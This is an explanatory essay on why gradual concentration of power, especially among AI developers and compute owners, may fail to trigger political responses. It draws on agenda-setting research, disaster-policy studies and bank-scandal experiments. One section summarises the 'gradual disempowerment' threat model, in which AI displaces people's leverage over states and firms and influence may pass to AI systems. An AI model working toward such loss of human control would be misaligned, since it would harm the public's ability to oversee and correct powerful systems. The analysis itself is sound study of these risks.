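# Why gradual change fails to trigger political responses to concentrated power

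## What is the argument that gradual concentration of power escapes a political response?

Concentrated power is the ability of a few companies, officials or agencies to decide matters for many people who cannot easily refuse, replace or overrule them. Societies have often pushed back against it with antitrust laws, regulation, strikes and votes. A political response is organised resistance, legislation, enforcement or an electoral penalty that targets whoever is gaining the power. Political scientists have long found that governments tend to act after disasters, scandals and crises, and that institutions can change profoundly through small steps that few people notice. These findings suggest that a company or government could gain a great deal of power without provoking a response if it moved slowly enough. In the 2020s several researchers applied this idea to artificial intelligence (AI),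 where a handful of firms build the most capable systems.

### The chain and its weak points

According to this argument, power grows in steps too small to alarm anyone. Governments and voters have more problems than they can attend to, so they react mainly to visible events, especially what political scientists call focusing events, which are sudden, harmful, and known to the public and officials at about the same time. By the time the accumulated change is obvious, those who gained the power can block a response.

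Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, makes nearly all of this argument for a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. "Policy myopia" is the habit of putting visible crises ahead of invisible structural risks. Sahoo adds that every crisis uses up emergency funds, investigators and analysts, so institutions that might have dealt with the slow problem no longer can. In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. This is a speculative workshop paper, and these figures are not a forecast because they follow from the equations Sahoo chose.

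A political response can stop the concentration of power early, if people notice the steps and act effectively, or late, if a response still works after the power has accumulated. Let *n* be the chance that enough people notice early, *a* the chance that they act effectively if they do, and *r* the chance that a late response succeeds after an early one has failed. The chance that the power escapes both responses is then (1 − *na*)(1 − *r*). If *n* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the early response fails 70% of the time. The power then escapes in 7% of cases if a late response works nine times in ten, and in 63% if it works one time in ten. These inputs are invented, but they show how much the outcome depends on *r*. Where a late response still works, the effect of gradual change is limited to the delay and any harm that occurs in the meantime.

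*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for humanity as a whole. It considers humanity permanently disempowered only if people lose their influence and lastingly lack any realistic means to restore it. Both conditions could hold even if people kept their formal authority, including the vote.

How easily a late response succeeds depends on who holds the power. A company gains power through market share, capital and customers who come to depend on its products. Legislatures and courts still have authority over it, but it can lobby them or become too useful to restrain. A government already commands the police and writes many of the rules, so the response has to come from voters, judges, disobedient officials or crowds. The government may be weakening each of these as it gains power. Neither a company nor a government has to break a law, since a law's wording can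 stay the same while circumstances change. The two cases can also merge, as when a government relies on a company's systems to watch its citizens.

### How slow is gradual?

Change is gradual when each step is too small to prompt a reaction, and its speed is judged against how fast political institutions respond. A five-year shift is slow compared with a product launch but fast compared with a court case. The US Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020, and the trial court did not order remedies until September 2025. Luke Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity would grow nearly 400-fold during a five-year lawsuit.

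*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives an example in which two companies use 20% of the world's AI computing power ("compute") and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. In the example, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)^*t*, or roughly 27, 36, 47, 63 and 84% after each of the first five years. The companies gain half a percentage point in the first month. They pass 50% a little after the third year, and nobody would have reason to notice the day it happened. American voters would get one or two presidential elections in those five years.

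Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and the two companies cannot keep growing faster than the rest of the world for long once they use most of its resources. Still, the example shows how change can be too gradual to make the news but happen before courts can respond.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the best-known AI version of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The rest of the control is implicit and comes from institutions' need for people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it cannot neglect or antagonise too many of them, and any of them may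 refuse an order. Firms need workers, who then have money to spend as customers. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen it absent.

AI could remove people's leverage over firms and governments. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions fall behind firms that delegate to faster and cheaper machines. People stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which speeds up the replacement. As wages shrink relative to the economy, unions and consumers lose leverage, and governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which draw their income from oil or similar sources and have less need to listen to their citizens. All of this could happen without anyone planning it and without a sudden leap in any AI system's ability.

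Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice power gradually concentrating and stop it. Noticing is hard because the process may look like prosperity, with output growing, public services improving, and people getting richer in absolute terms while their share of influence falls. Acting is hard because a remedy in one area weakens people's position in another. If the state distributes the wealth that AI creates, citizens depend on the state and lose the bargaining power they had as taxpayers. Companies can also spend their growing profits on shaping policy and opinion. Reversal becomes hard once automated police and armies can predict unrest and never refuse an order.

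*Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI use, concludes that legislatures must pass such a tax before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Norway weakens the comparison with rentier states, because it was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A rich democracy that slowly stops needing its people is more like Norway than like a monarchy that had oil before it had elections, although Norway never stopped needing its workers.

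Kulveit and colleagues also describe something wider than concentrated power. They think much of the lost influence could pass to AI systems, leaving no small group of people in charge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a more direct link to concentration. It describes the economic power of AI's owners becoming political power, with ordinary people's interests counting for less in major decisions. The early steps could be modest. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with machines working alone.

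In an earlier account, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" scenario in which small AI harms wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event brings collapse. That shock is visible, but it arrives when the society can no longer recover from it. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues may not include a shock.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to both because the feedback in these scenarios only ever makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He sees more opposition in history. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers struck for limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that the workers whom AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise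 than weavers were. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt the technology in different ways and at different speeds.

Jedlička's objection works well against the claim that nobody will notice, but less well against the claim that nobody will succeed in resisting, since he grants that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The Luddites were also defending their livelihoods, and people can fight over jobs without paying attention to who controls the machines. Kulveit and colleagues, for their part, make a theoretical case. They propose ways to measure human influence but do not show that it is falling, and by the figure they cite, labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century.

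### Is power over AI concentrating?

If power over AI is spreading out, the lack of a political response needs no special explanation. Measures of whether it is spreading out give conflicting results, partly because they count different things.

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its estimate does not capture every owner. Use is more dispersed. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading independent developers, probably used 15 to 20% of the operating total at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together used less than half, though Epoch AI treats these numbers as tentative. Chip owners and developers also depend on each other. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own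 virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A developer has less independent power than its revenue suggests if its cloud provider can shut off its compute.

Funding and revenue are concentrated in the same two developers. MarketScale reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised $242.6 billion of the $305.6 billion in venture funding that went to the companies on Forbes's 2026 list of 50 private AI firms. Developments Today's *The AI market is growing fast and narrowing at the top*, a second-hand summary, puts the pair's share of AI start-ups' revenue at 89%. Both counts overstate the two firms' dominance of the whole field because they leave out Google and Meta, which are not start-ups. The trend in spending is stronger evidence. Anthropic's spending on compute has quadrupled each year and OpenAI's has tripled, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing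 by 4x per year*, while the capital spending of the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year.

Leadership, however, keeps changing hands. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) traced it from OpenAI in autumn 2025 to Google and then, by spring, to Anthropic, with OpenAI closing the gap again in April. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that a quarter later Anthropic was growing more slowly and making an operating loss on revenue of $17 billion. This rivalry gives customers alternatives, but it offers much less to a citizen who objects to what all the leading firms are doing.

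The best evidence of dispersal comes from open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo. The gap at launch was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, so there is no clear trend.

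Other measures are a little less favourable. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening since October 2025. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private tests are probably the better guide to ability, because developers can tune models to public ones. None of these comparisons can include unreleased models.

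A lag of some months between closed and open models matters for power because users can replace a closed model with an open one that is slightly less capable. They still need chips to run it, and they depend on a few companies continuing to release their best models for free.

All these figures concern companies. For states, one available measure is the number of large data centres in each country. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in mid-2026, and the United States had most of the rest. The US government therefore has legal authority over most of the biggest sites, but these counts do not measure how much power its officials have gained over their own citizens.

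### What would count against the argument

If a slow accumulation of power drew a political response without a disaster or scandal, that would be evidence against the argument. A few such cases would be exceptions, but if they were common, the claim that political responses depend on a triggering event would be false.

Crises that exposed a dangerous concentration of power and drew no response are less direct evidence against the argument. They do not refute it, because an event can be necessary for a response without being sufficient. But if crises usually pass without a response too, slowness explains little, and inaction must have another cause, perhaps lobbying or voters who do not mind. A response that came decades late and still broke up the power would weaken the last link in the argument, on which the arithmetic above depends most.

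The argument can become impossible to refute, because some scandal precedes almost every law and a defender can almost always find a trigger after the fact. A fair test has to define in advance what counts as an event and how soon the response must follow, and then check whether the response was already under way before the event. A sample of famous struggles will also make resistance look more common than it was, because historians write about the monopolies that parliaments fought and the rulers whom crowds resisted, while a slow gain in power that nobody opposed may leave hardly any record.

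## How does a problem get a government's attention?

Political scientists use the term "agenda setting" for the process by which some problems get a government's attention and others do not. The best-known account is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy.

### Problems, proposals and politics

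Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model of how organisations decide. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and opportunities for a decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon divided these elements into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that people want the government to address. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists draft and revise, often long before anyone in power wants one. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want, and the national mood, meaning what elected officials believe the public wants.

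A policy window is a short period in which change is possible because a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Policy entrepreneurs are the people or organisations that prepare a proposal and push it through when a window opens. The USA Patriot Act shows how much this preparation matters. It widened police and intelligence powers within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the official commission on the attacks did not report until 2004. The political right had wanted many of the Act's provisions for years, as Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft.

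Officials learn of problems through indicators, feedback and focusing events. Indicators are statistics such as the crime rate or a company's market share. Feedback is information about how existing programmes are working. Kingdon thought that indicators and feedback often need "a little push" from a focusing event, such as a crisis or disaster, before officials pay attention. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, also says that statistical changes often go ignored, but that the rise in opioid deaths in the early 2000s drew American policymakers' attention.

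Kingdon used air travel as one of his examples. Cars kill far more people than airliners do, but road deaths happen a few at a time in thousands of places, while an airliner crash kills many people at once. Crashes that come close together attract still more attention. Airliners crashed in San Diego in 1978 and in Chicago in 1979, less than a year apart. Birkland recounts that the transport specialists Kingdon interviewed mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979.

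A slow gain in corporate power shows up in indicators such as market shares, profits and lobbying budgets, much as road deaths show up in statistics, rather than in a single event like a plane crash. It produces little feedback, because feedback requires a programme already meant to deal with the problem. Antitrust agencies provide some when they lose a case, but only about the kinds of power that antitrust law covers.

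A window can also open in the politics stream, after an election, a change of administration or a shift in the national mood. Elections come on schedule, and a new government may want a fight with big business for its own reasons. A slow problem can then reach the agenda without a disaster, though it has to compete with every other cause whose supporters were waiting for the same election.

The Commons Library, an online collection of resources for campaigners, draws on Kingdon's book to list reasons why policy windows close: the problem seems fixed, people decide that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal wins out. Birkland argues that if opponents of change slow the process down, the debate moves from alarm at what happened to the cost of doing anything about it. A large company can wait, since it employs its lawyers and lobbyists whether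 or not a window is open. It can also make the problem seem fixed by supporting a weak law.

### Does a slow rise in corporate power count as a focusing event?

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. Under his definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a definable area or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously". Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

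Suppose a company's share of an essential market rises by two percentage points a year for 20 years. The overall rise is gradual, and although some steps in it may be sudden, such as a merger or the collapse of a rival, each one looks like ordinary business. It is harder to judge whether the rise is rare, because many companies gain market share but few become so powerful that a whole society cannot refuse them. An official watching the early years cannot tell whether this company will become that powerful.

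The rise could meet the criterion of harm, since Birkland's definition includes possible future harm. Somebody would still have to persuade the public that dependence on the company is harmful in itself, perhaps while its products are getting better and cheaper. Some of the harm would fall on definable communities, such as rivals, suppliers and workers who lose their jobs. These groups are likely to complain first, and about their own losses. The loss of influence over the company is spread across everyone who depends on it, and each person loses only a little.

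Policymakers and the public would also learn of the rise at different times, whereas a minister and a television viewer hear about a plane crash within the same hour. The company's managers would know first, then investors and perhaps a specialist regulator, and most voters would find out years later or never. The company would therefore have time to prepare its defence before most people knew about the rise.

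The slow rise clearly fails on suddenness and simultaneous discovery, and the other criteria are debatable. These failures don't rule out government attention, because COVID-19 took over the agenda despite doing badly on the same test. DeLeo and colleagues judged that the pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden by the standard of an earthquake, it was not confined to one area, and American officials knew of it before the public did. They counted mentions of new infectious diseases in the Congressional Record and the *New York Times* over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. Each additional 1.7 million COVID-19 cases, one standard deviation, was associated with almost 70% more entries in the Record and over 300% more stories in the newspaper. These percentages are probably too low, because coefficients from this type of regression are normally on a logarithmic scale. On that scale,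 the result for Congress is roughly a doubling.

Birkland's criteria therefore describe one common way for problems to get attention, but some can get it without meeting them all. DeLeo and colleagues suggest placing problems on a continuum by how long they last and how quickly their indicators accumulate. COVID-19 lasted a long time, and its indicators accumulated quickly. H5N1 avian influenza also lasted for years, but its indicators accumulated slowly, and it never infected more than 120 people a year. Even so, American policymakers reorganised how they would manage a health emergency and revisited the liability laws for vaccines.

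Avian influenza is evidence that slow problems can draw a response, since it accumulates slowly and lasts for years, as growing corporate power does. But the conditions for a response were favourable, because health agencies were already counting infections and had a duty to prepare, and no industry stood to lose its position if they did. The measures also prepared the country for a pandemic without removing the cause of one. Such preparation is less useful against concentrated power, where people would need to change the cause itself.

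### Why public attention fades

Attention may not last long enough for a government to act on it. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, describes an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages:

1. Before the public takes an interest, the condition exists and may already alarm some experts.
2. The public discovers the problem, often after dramatic events, and is both alarmed and confident that society can solve it soon.
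3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from large groups, some of whom benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and usually another issue is by then entering its second stage.
5. The problem settles at a low level of attention, with occasional revivals. This level is still higher than before the discovery, and the agencies and programmes that the government set up in the meantime usually survive.

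Downs thought that three traits made a problem likely to go through the issue-attention cycle. First, most people suffer from it much less than some minority does, usually one that makes up less than 15% of the population. Second, the arrangements that cause it greatly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, it is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Corporate power has the second and third traits, since millions of customers like the products and market shares are dull to watch on television. It has the first only in part. Rivals and displaced workers may be a small minority, but nearly everyone can lose influence over a company, and each person loses too little for it to hold their attention.

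Downs adds that conditions are usually far worse before the public becomes interested than afterwards, and gives American poverty, racism and malnutrition as examples. Those problems had already eased somewhat by the time they got attention. There is no reason to expect the same of concentrated power. If it keeps growing, it will be greater when the public notices it than at any time before.

Other parts of Downs's account are more encouraging. The Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the US government's "War on Poverty", was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a public issue. A brief burst of attention can leave behind an agency that keeps working on a slow problem. Downs also observed that public concern about the environment had grown much faster than the environment itself had changed, so attention can change suddenly without a sudden change in conditions. His essay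 generalises from a few American issues and does not test the cycle statistically.

### Long stability and sudden change

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied how these bursts of attention affect policy over decades. Their theory of punctuated equilibrium holds that policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes abruptly. They note in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that the US government did not create Medicare, its health insurance for older people, through a series of small adjustments. During the quiet periods, negative feedback dominates, meaning a push for change provokes enough resistance to cancel it. Positive feedback takes over during the bursts, as attention attracts more attention and politicians join a cause because others have joined it.

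The quiet periods often depend on a "policy monopoly", a small group of officials, legislators and industry specialists who run a policy area without interference from others. In American nuclear power, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose job included promoting civilian nuclear energy, ran the field with a single joint committee of Congress, and the accepted image of the technology was of cheap, abundant and safe energy. In the 1970s that image changed to one of a risky technology that needed careful regulation. Several congressional committees claimed a say in nuclear policy, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced the Atomic Energy Commission.

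Baumgartner and Jones, whose history Birkland retells, found that the policy monopoly protecting the American nuclear industry had collapsed by 1974. Many people believe that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island caused the industry's decline, but that accident happened five years later, in 1979. A well-connected industry had lost its political protection without a disaster at one of its plants. Anyone who looked only for a trigger would probably have credited the accident with a change that had already happened.

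### How friction delays a response

*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) attributes both the stillness of policy and its bursts of change to "friction". The friction begins with attention, because governments have more information than they can use, and officials tend to fix on one indicator and neglect the others. Before photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq made the issue vivid in 2004, American policymakers already had plenty of information about problems there and treated it as irrelevant. Institutions add to the friction because legislators, agencies and courts have to agree before anything happens, and opponents can block a change at each stage.

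When officials neglect an issue, the gap between policy and actual conditions grows until nobody can ignore it. Officials then rush to close the gap, which Jones and Baumgartner call "error," and often go too far.

They turned this idea into a simulation. In each period, a random signal *S*, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve), adds to the pressure left over from earlier periods. If the accumulated pressure exceeds a threshold *C*, the response is *R* = β*S*, where β sets the strength of a full response. Otherwise, *R* = λβ*S*, where λ is between 0 and 1, and the unanswered part of the signal carries over. There is no response below the threshold when λ = 0, and no friction when λ = 1. Pressure can also "blow over" when a signal in the opposite direction cancels it.

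Over a million simulated periods with appreciable friction, most responses were tiny and a few were huge. Kurtosis measures this pattern and is higher when more of the variation comes from extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. With a high threshold and λ at 0.4, the responses had a kurtosis of about 371, although the input signals were normally distributed.

Jones and Baumgartner used real data from the US federal budget, taking the annual percentage change, after inflation, in each spending category from 1947 to 2003. The typical programme grew by about 4% a year. Most changes were small and tightly clustered, but a few were enormous. Both tiny and enormous changes were more common than in a normal distribution. Other researchers found similar patterns in the budgets of American cities, Texas school districts, Danish local authorities and the British and German governments.

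Jones and Baumgartner conclude that the pattern of budget changes, including the huge ones, comes from friction in how governments respond, with too little reaction to most signals and too much to a few, and not from wars and recessions alone. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences is close to normal if none of them dominates, even when each is very irregular. If officials weighed many indicators and adjusted spending in proportion, budget changes should therefore look roughly normal. When Jones and Baumgartner added five highly irregular variables with equal weights, the sum had a kurtosis of 2.94, almost exactly that of a normal distribution. When they gave one variable 80% of the weight, the kurtosis rose to 5.65.

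The argument is good but not conclusive. A major war moves many indicators at once, so the influences are not fully independent. Jones and Baumgartner also pooled the spending categories because each series was short. Pooling steady programmes with volatile ones produces many tiny changes and a few huge ones, even if each programme's changes are normally distributed. Their example with one dominant variable includes lopsided attention but no accumulation of pressure, so the budget pattern alone cannot prove that pressure had built up.

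*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) provides more direct evidence that institutions matter, using several decades of records from the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In each country, friction increased as issues moved through the policy cycle towards a final decision, as one would expect if each additional stage gives someone another chance to block the change.

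### What if power raises the threshold?

In the simulation, the researcher sets a fixed threshold, but a company that is gaining power may be able to raise it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pressure for a response grows by 1 a year and the government acts when pressure reaches a threshold of 10. The response comes in year 10. If the company's growing power raises the threshold by 0.5 a year, pressure doesn't reach it until year 20, when both are 20. The response then comes ten years later and is twice as large.

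In general, if the threshold rises by *g* a year, the response comes in year 10/(1 − *g*), as long as *g* is below 1:

| Rise in the threshold each year | Year of the response | Size of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 or more | never | none |

If pressure keeps accumulating, friction alone should make the response late, and probably excessive, but not prevent it. For no response ever to come, the threshold must rise with power at least as fast as the pressure does. But a response in year 100 is not much different in practice from none, so a company doesn't need the threshold to keep up with the pressure completely. Each equal increase in *g* also delays the response by more than the one before. Raising *g* from 0 to 0.25 adds about three years, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 20.

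The same arithmetic shows how large a scandal must be to trigger a response. If the threshold rises by 0.5 a year, a scandal has to add 5 to the pressure in year 10, but only 2.5 in year 15. If the threshold rises by 1 a year, the scandal has to add 10 whenever it happens. If the threshold rises by 1.5 a year, the amount the scandal has to add grows every year, from 15 in year 10 to 20 in year 20.

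Small concessions can also postpone the response. Suppose minor rules and voluntary promises deal with 40% of each year's new pressure, the same fraction as λ in the simulation above. With a fixed threshold of 10, the response then comes in about year 17. If the threshold also rises by 0.5 a year, the response comes in year 100. The concessions may do some good, and to that extent they leave less to respond to.

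A government may also never respond because people grow used to the situation, even if the threshold stays fixed and the company blocks nothing. If a tenth of the accumulated pressure fades each year, the pressure levels off just short of 10 and never crosses the threshold.

Jones and Baumgartner give some reason to think that a threshold could rise. They argue that political action meets resistance when opponents make the effort to use the system to block it. A richer company can make more of that effort. But they expect resistance to weaken as the signal gets stronger, because people who might have resisted a small change join others in supporting a large one. A dominant company also makes enemies among its rivals, suppliers and customers, some of whom have money and lobbyists. Growing power could therefore lower the threshold for a while and raise it later, once the rivals have gone and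 the customers have no alternative. The budget data cannot settle this, because they record how much spending changed but not how hard anyone fought to prevent it.

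## Do disasters and scandals change policy?

Many disasters and scandals don't produce a political response, though the argument that gradual change fails to trigger one assumes that they do. Much depends on who has organised before the event, which party holds power, and whether somebody has a bill ready.

### Disasters without advocates

Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared how American policy responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After an earthquake, seismologists and engineers who had worked for years on making buildings safer came to Congress with proposals. Hurricanes had no comparable group of specialists at the time, so the hearings focused on relief money.

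Political scientists call such a problem a "policy without a public". People who lose a house in a hurricane want to rebuild it, and most have no reason to keep campaigning once they have. A stricter building code would most help the victims of future storms, who don't yet know who they are. A hurricane also has no culprit to campaign against.

An oil spill has a culprit, and environmental groups had organised against the oil industry well before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued over a general law on oil spills for about 15 years, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, organised supporters and opponents of nuclear power each used it to press the case they were already making.

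Like an oil spill, corporate power has a culprit. But most of the people who would gain from limiting it are like future hurricane victims, because they don't know which of them will one day need an alternative to the dominant company. Rivals and suppliers already know they would benefit, and they have lobbyists. A law they shape after a scandal may protect them and leave everyone else as dependent on the company as before.

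When both sides have organised, an event can even help the side it seemed to discredit. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* summarises a study of American state gun laws from 1989 to 2014 by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin. They defined a mass shooting as one that killed at least four people and had no connection with gangs, drugs, other crime or the killer's family. In the year after a mass shooting, Republican-controlled legislatures introduced 50% more gun bills than in other years and passed 120% more laws loosening gun rules. Democratic-controlled legislatures introduced 11% more bills. The shootings drew legislators' attention to guns, and the party in power used that attention to pursue policies it already favoured.

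The balance shifted after gun control campaigners built their own organisations, including Everytown for Gun Safety, which grew out of the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. According to UCLA Anderson Review, states passed 42 laws tightening gun rules in 2020 and 14 loosening them. That fits Birkland's emphasis on advocates, although the count includes laws unrelated to any recent shooting. Later research described in ProMarket found that mass shootings did not change how state legislators voted on gun bills. If so, campaigners probably succeed more by changing who sits in the legislature and which bills reach a vote than by persuading sitting legislators after a shooting.

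### Disasters in 85 countries

Case studies may overstate how often disasters change policy, because researchers tend to choose disasters that were followed by change. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries. Under the Hyogo Framework for Action, an international agreement on reducing disaster risk, governments graded their own progress on 22 measures from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). The researchers compared how much each country's average grade rose between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards that struck it in 2007–2011, and with the deaths, people affected and economic losses. They expressed the hazard and damage figures relative to each country's own long-term average, because a normal year in one country would be a terrible one in another.

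Countries that suffered more than usual from disasters did not improve their policies more than the others. The correlation was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Adjusting for national income, the type of hazard and a country's starting policy grade did not change this. Japan's economic losses were 3.4 times their long-term average, in a period that included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and its grade did not change. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times their average, and its grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest rise.

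Governments may have graded themselves generously, and the grades cover only preparation for natural hazards. They would hardly reflect a change like Japan's replacement of its nuclear regulator in 2012, after the tsunami crippled the Fukushima power station. An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions, as the gun laws suggest. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that worse disasters reliably bring bigger reforms.

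They also contain some evidence against the argument about gradual change. Of the 85 countries, 63 reported an improvement, and how much they improved had little to do with how badly they had suffered. Unless governments were overstating their progress, most of them did slow, dull work on a long-term problem without a recent catastrophe to prompt it, though they did have an international agreement and a form to fill in every two years. But as with the preparations for avian influenza, no industry stood to lose its position.

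### What news of a scandal does to public opinion

Corporate scandals bear more directly on concentrated power, because the response they call for targets a powerful company. The accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on corporate governance in 2002, only weeks after House Republicans had opposed it. In *Banklash* (2024), Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested one step in this sequence, whether news of a bank scandal makes people want stricter regulation.

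In early 2020 the researchers surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. That spring, 17,474 of them took part in an experiment in which each person read one of eight articles based on real news reports. Five of the articles described a scandal at a large bank, such as Wells Fargo or Deutsche Bank. One gave the bare facts, two added comments from a party of the left or the right, one described how banks had captured their regulators, and one told a victim's story. A control group read about the ordinary business of a company that was not a bank, such as the French supermarket chain Carrefour. Everyone then reacted to six statements, including one that executives whose excessive risks endanger jobs and the economy should go to jail.

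The five scandal articles raised support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This is 13 to 17% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. An average rise of 0.11 is equivalent to one reader in nine moving up a full point and the rest not moving. The articles' effects did not differ significantly from one another. An article praising the bank had no significant effect.

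Between August and October 2020, Culpepper and colleagues repeated the test with different banks and different scandals, using only the article about captured regulators. This time the average rise was 0.06, about half as large. The results by country were uneven:

| Country | First experiment (all scandal articles together) | Second experiment (new scandal) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Significant rise | Rise of 0.09 |
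| France | Significant rise | Rise of 0.10 |
| Germany | Significant rise | No significant effect |
| Switzerland | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| United Kingdom | No significant effect | Rise of 0.10 |
| United States | Significant rise | No significant effect |

Most of the differences between countries are small enough to be due to chance. Switzerland is the most likely exception. The Swiss trusted big banks more than people in the other five countries did, so there may have been less resentment for the articles to stir up. Culpepper and colleagues attribute the second American result to the heated election campaign of autumn 2020. If they are right, a scandal that breaks at a bad time may have little effect even in a country where an earlier one had an effect.

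The effect is real but modest, and the researchers measured it just after people had finished reading. A real scandal lasts for weeks and reaches people repeatedly, so its effect could be larger, or it could fade once news coverage ends. The six statements cover jail terms, bonuses, tax loopholes, punishments for cheating customers, officials who take jobs at banks they used to regulate, and whether heavy regulation would reduce lending. None is about whether the banks should be smaller or easier to do without. The experiment therefore measures support for policing what banks do, which could grow while the banks' power stays the same.

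None of the articles described the banks' growing power without a scandal, so the comparison that the argument about gradual change most needs is missing. The article on captured regulators came closest, and it had about as much effect as the one with the bare facts, but it too was about a scandal. Perhaps readers would react just as strongly to a plain account of how officials move back and forth between banks and the agencies that oversee them. If they did, the problem with slow change would be a lack of publicity, which a good journalist could fix.

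### How outrage could beat lobbying

Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, two of the three researchers behind the bank experiment, built a wider theory in their 2026 book *Billionaire Backlash*. They assume that large companies normally get their way on regulation because they follow every detail of it and most voters don't. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026), Lee described to Grossmann how a scandal can change this.

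The theory depends on latent opinion, or views that people hold but do not act on until something makes them salient. A senator can safely ignore a million customers who each privately suspect that banks cheat. When a scandal is all over the news, the suspicion becomes common knowledge, meaning that people know others share it and can expect them to be angry too. The senator also knows this, and that defending the bank would now be politically damaging.

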